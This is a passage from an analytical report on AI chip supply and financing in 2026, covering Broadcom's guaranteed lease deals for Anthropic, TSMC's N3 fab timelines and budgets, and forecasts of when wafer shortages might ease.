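The chip executives Hock Tan and Lip-Bu Tan spoke on a panel at a conference held by the Singaporean bank DBS, whose chief executive, Tan Su Shan, moderated. According to *‘Wasting money, spending tokens’* (Tan and Tan, 2026), the subject was where the next trillion dollars of AI investment would come from.

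Fuller accounts show that Hock Tan did not think the shortages of wafers and memory were nearly over, although the short Reuters dispatch could suggest that they were. Deutscher (2026), in *Intel, Broadcom CEOs flag AI industry challenges at financial event*, reported that he expected the chip shortage to ease by 2028 or 2029, and thought demand for computing capacity could exceed supply into 2030. He was also more careful about capital than the headlines were, saying it "might be the biggest constraint". According to 李, in *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒，AI发展最大制约因素是资本*, he expected power to become easier to get as companies finished new infrastructure, but thought the capital problem would be harder to solve.

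He argued that the money depends on returns that most customers have yet to see. Tan and Tan quote him as saying that most companies "cannot find any return on investment" from AI and are spending money to learn what it can do. He compared them to a child who spends $10 in a game arcade in ten minutes and learns nothing. If those companies stop experimenting before they find profitable uses, the AI developers will lose revenue that they need to pay for chips. 李 reported that OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of $50 billion in September, but the company was still losing money because of what it spends on training.

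Lip-Bu Tan largely agreed. He named "capital and the cost of capital" as the challenge ahead and said investors would eventually want a return. He also said that cheap open models from Chinese developers were good enough for many users, which could make it harder to earn a return on the most expensive systems. Deutscher reported that Tan's own company, Intel, was still short of chips at the time and could meet only half of its orders.

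Some evidence supported their concern. Firmus Grid, an Australian data-centre company backed by Nvidia, had withdrawn its plan to list shares the week before. Yet Intel had sold about $20 billion of shares in August, according to 龙 in *英特尔和博通CEO同日警告：资本已成AI最大瓶颈*, and Broadcom was seeking more than $50 billion from investors to pay for OpenAI's chips.

### How Broadcom helps its customers pay

Broadcom's growth depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, which, unlike Google and Microsoft, cannot yet pay for much of their hardware from their profits. In June Broadcom set up a financing programme called the AI XPV Platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Apollo (2026) said the aim was to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028, starting with $35 billion to finance a little over one gigawatt for Anthropic.

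Anthropic does not buy the chips in this arrangement. Investors lend money to a company created for the purpose, known as a special purpose vehicle, which buys the hardware and leases it to Anthropic. The vehicle uses the rent to repay its lenders. Wallstreetcn's June report on the deal gives its structure:

| Part | Amount | Return to investors | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
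| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left over | No |

Quartz (2026) also reported that Broadcom backed the two senior parts, the A1 and A2 notes. If Anthropic stops paying rent, the vehicle can sell the chips to repay the lenders, and Broadcom must make up any shortfall on those notes. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with all $30 billion of them outstanding and the chips sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would owe $18 billion, and the holders of the B notes would get nothing from the sale.

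The guarantee makes borrowing much cheaper. At the B notes' rate of 8.5 per cent, the A2 notes would cost $660 million more a year. That figure somewhat overstates the saving, because holders of unguaranteed senior debt would be repaid before the B noteholders and so would probably accept a lower rate. Broadcom bears the risk in exchange for selling the chips. That risk is greatest when the whole industry is in trouble, because a slump that left Anthropic unable to pay would also reduce the price of used accelerators.

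In August Broadcom was discussing more than $60 billion of further debt with Apollo and Blackstone, according to *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026). On Broadcom's September call, finance chief Amie Thuener said the company was helping the two AI developers "bridge the gap" between their cash flow and the investment they needed up front, SiliconANGLE reported. On 26 October, three banks and Blackstone announced a $63 billion deal to lease Broadcom hardware to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom guaranteed an amount equal to the senior debt, which was about $43.5 billion according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*.

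KSL put the maximum guarantee in the June deal at $29 billion. The two guarantees total about $72.5 billion, more than five times the $13.7 billion of free cash flow Broadcom generated in the quarter to early August. Broadcom would have to pay the full amount only if Anthropic defaulted early and the chips were almost worthless. The credit-rating agency Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that its risk would rise if it made several such deals in a short time.

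Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the cost of the five-year lease, although it may bring in another lender. Broadcom could convert the debt into Anthropic shares. Anthropic says in its prospectus that having Broadcom as both supplier and lender creates potential conflicts of interest. It also warns that if it missed certain payments, much of the lease could fall due immediately and its access to the $42 billion could be restricted at the same time.

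These deals indicate roughly how much capital the plans require. If every gigawatt cost $35 billion, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion. By the end of October, Broadcom's partners had arranged $98 billion, or 14 per cent of that. The first deal covers somewhat more than a gigawatt, so the total may be lower, but it would still be many times what Anthropic and OpenAI earn in a year.

### Can the March and October statements both be true?

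Ramachandran and Hock Tan were talking about different periods. In March, Ramachandran described parts that his customers were waiting for in 2026, while in October Tan described what would hold back AI as it continued to grow. Customers had already ordered the wafers for the rest of 2026, and a lack of capital would mainly affect chips that no one had yet ordered. Tan's forecast that the wafer shortage would not ease until 2028 or 2029 is consistent with Ramachandran's account of a shortage in 2026.

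Unlike a shortage of wafers, a shortage of capital would make customers order less of everything, and the queues for wafers, memory and lasers would shorten. That had not happened by October. Intel was filling half its orders, and Wei said that TSMC's customers were still raising their forecasts. Tan's remark is best read as a prediction about Broadcom's customers, particularly the two that rely on borrowed money. By contrast, Chiam and colleagues thought in March that the big cloud companies would spend even more if they could get the silicon.

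The speakers' interests also differ. Ramachandran sells transceiver chips and benefits when customers order early. Tan has to convince investors that Broadcom can deliver what it has forecast, so it suits him to say that shortages are being overcome. His warning about capital did less to reassure them. Broadcom's shares fell 1.9 per cent that day, although other chip shares fell too. Two weeks later, in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), Tan said that the new deal "validates that there is capital available" for AI's growth. By then he had an interest in promoting the deal, and the lenders had asked Broadcom to guarantee more than two-thirds of the money.

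## New factories and when the shortage could ease

TSMC needs years to increase wafer production, even with plenty of money. Wei estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. On that schedule, a fab begun in 2026 would open in 2028 or 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031.

### From empty land to working chips

A chip maker first needs land with enough electricity and water. A large chip factory draws as much power as a small city, so the local utility may have to build new lines. The foundations have to be heavy because the machines position wafers to within a few nanometres, and vibration from a passing lorry could disturb them.

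Once the shell is up, contractors fit out the cleanroom with air filters and with pipes for gases, chemicals and very pure water. Engineers then install the machines. An EUV lithography machine weighs more than 100 tonnes, arrives in pieces and takes months to assemble and adjust. Machines account for most of a fab's cost, so a company unsure about demand can finish the building and leave it empty for a while.

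The new line must then be qualified. The chip maker runs test wafers until the results match those of an existing line, and customers check that their own chips work when made on the new one. Volume production starts only after that, and at first it is small. If a new fab goes from processing 10,000 wafers a month at a yield of 60 per cent to 30,000 at 80 per cent, it produces four times as many working dies from three times as many wafers.

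TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows how long it takes to bring a new factory into production. The company announced in December 2022 that it had started building the fab and expected to make 3-nanometre chips there in 2026. It finished the structure in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and was still installing machines in October 2026. It now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, about two years after completing the building.

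### The new N3 fabs

TSMC announced three additions to its N3 capacity in April 2026 and a fourth in October. The dates below are for the start of volume production. Wei gave them on TSMC's April call and, according to 张's transcript, on its October call.

| Fab | Date given in April | Date given in October |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, new fab | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
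| Tainan, further fab | Not announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 | 2028 |

No planned dates slipped between April and October, and Arizona's moved slightly earlier. The record is worse over a longer period. Arizona's new date is still at least half a year later than the one TSMC gave in 2022, and TSMC originally planned to make older kinds of chip at the Japanese fab, with production by the end of 2027.

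The additional Tainan fab should open about a year and a half after TSMC announced it, which is less than the minimum time Wei gives for building a fab. TSMC had probably started work on the site before the announcement, or is using a building it had meant for something else. It could do the same again, so it may open fabs by 2028 that it hasn't yet announced.

N2 may ease the shortage sooner than any of these. TSMC began making N2 wafers in volume in late 2025 at two sites in Taiwan, and Wei said in October that he expected annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. When phone makers move their newest processors to N2, they free N3 wafers for other customers. But AI companies want N2 as well, and AMD plans to use it for parts of its next accelerator.

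### What the budget buys

TSMC started 2026 with a capital budget of $52 billion to $56 billion. In April it said it would spend close to the top of that range, and in July it raised the budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It had spent $101 billion over the previous three years combined. In October Huang left the 2026 budget unchanged and repeated that spending from 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher than in those three years.

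Some of the increase in TSMC's budget pays for higher prices rather than more machines. Wei cited higher machine prices as the second reason for the increase, after rising demand. The midpoint of the budget range rose by 15 per cent, but if machines cost 5 per cent more than TSMC had planned, the new budget buys only about 9 per cent more than the old one.

TSMC spent $40.6 billion on capital expenditure in the first three quarters, so it would need to spend at least $19.4 billion in the last quarter to reach the bottom of the range. The most it had spent in any of the first three quarters was $15.7 billion. If it falls short, late deliveries of machines would be one possible reason.

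Analysts expect TSMC to spend more in 2027. 张 cites forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average analyst forecast of $75 billion. Most of that money would not increase wafer output until 2028 or later, though spending on machines for buildings that are nearly ready could increase it sooner.

### The $265 billion for Arizona

In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) says the money will pay for four more facilities, making 12 in all, some for wafers and some for packaging.

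TSMC has set no end date for its $265 billion investment in Arizona. On the company's July call, Wei said it had a plan for spending the extra $100 billion but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and customers' demand. If TSMC spent a third of a $62 billion budget in Arizona every year, it would take almost 13 years to spend the full $265 billion. With the budget UBS forecasts for 2027, it would take about nine. Both estimates would be shorter after subtracting what TSMC has already spent.

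On 4 December TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab. President Trump told the audience that the investment was $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters that it was still $265 billion. GeekRadar reported that the company gave no production date for the new fab.

The first Arizona fab has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and the second is due to start in 2027. TSMC plans to make N2 and a later version, A16, at the third by the end of the decade. The company had begun early work on the fourth fab and its Arizona packaging plant by April, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). So only the second fab can add to the supply of N3 wafers in the next two years.

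Apple says the first fab is making more than 100 million chips for it in 2026. That would take about 14,000 wafers a month if each chip were the size of the phone processor in the earlier example, and fewer if many of them are small chips for watches. By Wedbush's estimate, TSMC's N3 lines make more than ten times that many wafers.

According to SemiAnalysis, WaferTech, an early TSMC fab in the United States, overran nearly every cost estimate after construction began and took four years to reach normal operation. Even then, its profit margins were "20–25% lower" than those of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs on the same products, which may mean percentage points. Wei said in April that TSMC had learned a lot in Arizona and was much more confident than a year before, and the earlier start date for the second fab supports his claim.

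Taiwan will get most of the new plants. Wei said in October that TSMC was building nearly 20 fabs around the world. He appears to have been counting plants that the company will build over the next few years, 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. The 13 in Taiwan include packaging plants. TSMC has given production dates for only a few of all these plants.

### Whether the machines will arrive on time

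TSMC became more cautious about its suppliers between July and October. In July, Huang said he did not foresee "any bottlenecks" in the company's expansion plans. In October, he said TSMC was working with its suppliers to prepare capacity well in advance despite a tight supply of machines, and his prepared remarks did not include July's assurance.

A shortage of one type of machine can limit a whole fab. Suppose an EUV machine exposes 150 wafers an hour, runs 80 per cent of the time, and must expose each wafer 20 times. It can handle about 4,300 finished wafers a month, so a fab that makes 30,000 a month needs seven machines. If one of the seven is late, the fab can finish only about 26,000, even if all its other equipment is in place.

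ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines, and one German company, Zeiss, makes their mirrors. Buyers usually wait a year or more for a machine after ordering it. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, said on TSMC's July call that ASML had just announced it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028. A machine delivered in early 2028 would take several months to install and test, and the first wafers would take about three months more. The extra machines could therefore help the Japanese fab and any that TSMC builds after it, but they will come too late for the fabs that open in 2027.

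TSMC does not plan to use ASML's newest and most expensive EUV machines, called high-NA, until 2030. Until then it will want the standard type, which Samsung, Intel and the memory makers also buy. Chan asked whether rivals might take more of ASML's output and build large capacity of their own. Wei replied by talking about technology and customers' trust, and did not say how many machines TSMC had reserved.

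Several companies make the machines that deposit and etch films, including Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Buyers can usually get these machines sooner than EUV machines. Lam said in January that its customers lacked the cleanroom space to take more machines, so the constraint was partly space rather than the supply of machines. As TSMC and the memory makers finish their buildings in 2027 and 2028, they will all want machines at about the same time, and delays could shift from construction to the supply of machines.

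### Why customers can't simply go to Samsung or Intel

Two other companies, Samsung and Intel, make advanced logic chips for customers. On the July call, Wei repeated a customer's remark that choosing a foundry technology is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven" and said that a chip company needs about five years to change foundries.

A chip's layout depends on the foundry's design rules, which set the smallest permitted widths and gaps for every layer, and on its models of how its transistors behave. Both differ between foundries, so engineers who move a chip to another foundry can keep the description of what it does but have to lay out the circuits again. The blocks that store data on the chip or send it off at high speed need the most work, because they depend on the exact behaviour of the transistors. Broadcom's tested blocks for XPUs are largely of this kind, so it would lose some of the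 advantage it sells if it moved.

The company then designs a test chip, waits about three months for wafers and measures the results. If they are good, it designs the full product, waits for wafers again and usually has to make at least one corrected version. A company that started in January 2027 might have a test chip by the end of that year, a complete design in late 2028 and a corrected chip in late 2029. It would sell the product in volume in 2030, when the accelerator it had wanted in 2027 would be obsolete. Customers therefore have to choose a second foundry for a future product rather than the current one.

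Five years is probably too long an estimate for a company that already works with the other foundry. Samsung has won some AI business, including a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla in 2025. In April, Charles Shi of the investment bank Needham pointed out that Samsung was making a new AI chip, the LPU, for Nvidia. Nvidia did not have to move a design, because it had acquired the business behind the chip and that business already used Samsung. Wei said TSMC was working on the next version with the customer.

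Intel has strong support from the US government, and Wei called it a "formidable" competitor. But in October it could fill only half of its orders. If those orders are for its newer nodes, Intel has little wafer capacity to offer TSMC's customers now, and its EMIB packaging may help them sooner.

### Terafab

Terafab would be a new competitor to TSMC, a new site for it, or possibly both. *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the governor of Texas announced in August that Musk's company SpaceX would build it in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. SpaceX plans to invest more than $16.8 billion in the first phase, and Texas offered a $30 million grant. Intel joined the project in April and is to contribute its knowledge of chip design, manufacturing and packaging.

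SpaceX has told investors that it and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework for Terafab. They still have to negotiate the individual projects, their timing and how much each company will spend. Terafab is therefore at an earlier stage than TSMC's fifth Arizona fab, since TSMC has a site for that fab and has committed to paying for it.

Musk and Wei also described TSMC's part differently. On 7 October, according to Zhang, Musk said that his own companies would build and manage Terafab, and that TSMC might rent some of the space but would have no further involvement. Eight days later Wei said that any fab TSMC used there "has to be run by TSMC". Both could get what they want if TSMC rented and ran one building while Musk's companies ran the rest. Intel's presence could make that awkward, because TSMC would be working next door to a rival that had helped to plan the project.

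TSMC might also build in Texas by itself. Wei said in October that the company had sent teams to assess the state, but TSMC had not announced a site, a budget or a timetable. If construction of either project began in early 2027, the first chips would come in 2029 or 2030, based on Wei's usual estimate. A new company without TSMC's experience would probably take longer.

### Forecasts of relief

Ramachandran was among the more optimistic forecasters. According to Liu's account of Ramachandran's March briefing, he expected optical supply problems to ease in 2027. Most later forecasts for advanced wafers are gloomier. After TSMC's April call, for example, TechSoda wrote in *TSMC Q1 Earnings* that supply would probably stay tight for three years.

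| Date in 2026 | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| March | Ramachandran, Broadcom | Relief as capacity grows, from about 2027 |
| March | Chiam and colleagues | TSMC short of demand for two years |
| April | TechSoda | Tight for three years |
| July | Robert Sanders, Deutsche Bank | Analysts assume the gap can close in three or four years |
| October | Hock Tan, Broadcom | Easing by 2028 or 2029 |
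| October | Lip-Bu Tan, Intel | Shortages for two or three more years |

Most of these forecasts start from TSMC's construction schedule, and several of the forecasters hear about demand from the same few cloud companies, so the forecasts are less independent than they look. EconoTimes wrote in December that pressure on wafers and packaging would last through 2027 and 2028, but gave no source.

In October, TSMC did not say when the shortage would ease. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Yet Zheng reported that Wei called the gap still large but would not predict whether it would widen or narrow. The two reports may refer to different periods. Little new N3 capacity will reach customers before late 2027, so a tighter year is easy to predict, but the gap after that depends on orders that customers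 have not yet placed.

A rough model shows how much easing the shortage depends on the four new fabs. It assumes that TSMC can make 180,000 N3 wafers a month at the end of 2026, as Wedbush estimated, and that customers want 30 per cent more, the lower of the figures Sanders mentioned. Each new fab's output rises steadily to 30,000 wafers a month over 18 months. The fabs start in April and August 2027 and April and July 2028. TSMC has not published the fabs' sizes, so the 30,000 is a guess.

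| End of year | Supply, wafers a month | Demand if it stops growing | Demand if it grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 180,000 | 234,000 | 234,000 |
| 2027 | 203,000 | 234,000 | 257,000 |
| 2028 | 263,000 | 234,000 | 283,000 |
| 2029 | 300,000 | 234,000 | 311,000 |

In the model, the shortage ends in the summer of 2028 if demand stops growing, but TSMC is still short of capacity at the end of 2029 if demand grows by only 10 per cent a year. The model leaves out the N5 machines that TSMC is converting, which would ease the shortage sooner, and customers who move from N3 to N2, which would reduce demand for N3. Even so, small differences in demand growth affect when the shortage ends more than opening a fab one quarter early does.

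The shortage of N3 wafers therefore looks unlikely to ease in 2027 unless demand falls. Shortages of lasers and transceiver boards are more likely to ease that year, because their makers can add production lines faster than TSMC can build fabs.

### How the industry could build too much

In the model's first case, TSMC has 66,000 wafers a month of unused capacity by the end of 2029, or 22 per cent of the total. This happens even without a fall in demand, because demand stops growing after TSMC has committed to the new fabs.

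Other suppliers would be in the same position. ASML's extra machines, Lumentum's next laser fab and much of Nittobo's new glass capacity are due in 2028 or soon after. Each company planned its expansion when customers were short of parts and asking for more. Some of those requests were probably inflated, and demand for the parts will be lower if some data centres aren't built for lack of money.

Investors were already worried in October, when Asian chip shares fell sharply around the time of TSMC's results, according to 박. They doubted that AI companies could keep paying for so much infrastructure, and they feared higher interest rates and calls to slow down AI development. TSMC answered that it had seen no sign of weakening demand. It said demand still exceeded what it could make, even after allowing for its customers' finances and the power supply for their data centres. It also raised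 its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from slightly above 40 per cent to about 44 per cent.

That is good evidence about 2026 and 2027, but much weaker evidence about 2029. In July, Wei said he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but was "not very sure" about a possible dip before then.

TSMC could build somewhat more capacity than it can fill and still meet its long-term target of a gross margin of 56 per cent or more. Suppose it sells a wafer for $20,000 that costs $7,000 to make in a full fab, including $5,000 for the wafer's share of fixed costs, mainly the machines. If the fab runs at 78 per cent of capacity, the fixed cost per wafer rises to about $6,400 and the margin falls from 65 to 58 per cent. At half capacity, the margin would be 40 per cent. Margins would be lower at new fabs, whose machines are not yet paid off, and at fabs abroad.

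It would affect toolmakers more. In the model, TSMC adds 60,000 wafers a month of N3 capacity during 2028. If it then needed no more, its orders for new N3 machines would drop to almost nothing, even though customers were still buying as many wafers as before. Board and substrate makers with lower margins than TSMC would also be less able to absorb mistakes.

TSMC can slow down if it sees the change in time. Before it installs machines in a new fab, it can leave the building empty or equip it for a newer node, as it did at Kaohsiung after the last shortage. It may have less freedom in Arizona. The Department of Commerce presented the extra $100 billion as a result of the January 2026 trade and investment deal between the United States and Taiwan, so postponing those fabs could cause a political dispute as well as disappoint customers. But Wei has refused to give a firm schedule, which leaves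 TSMC some room to postpone them.
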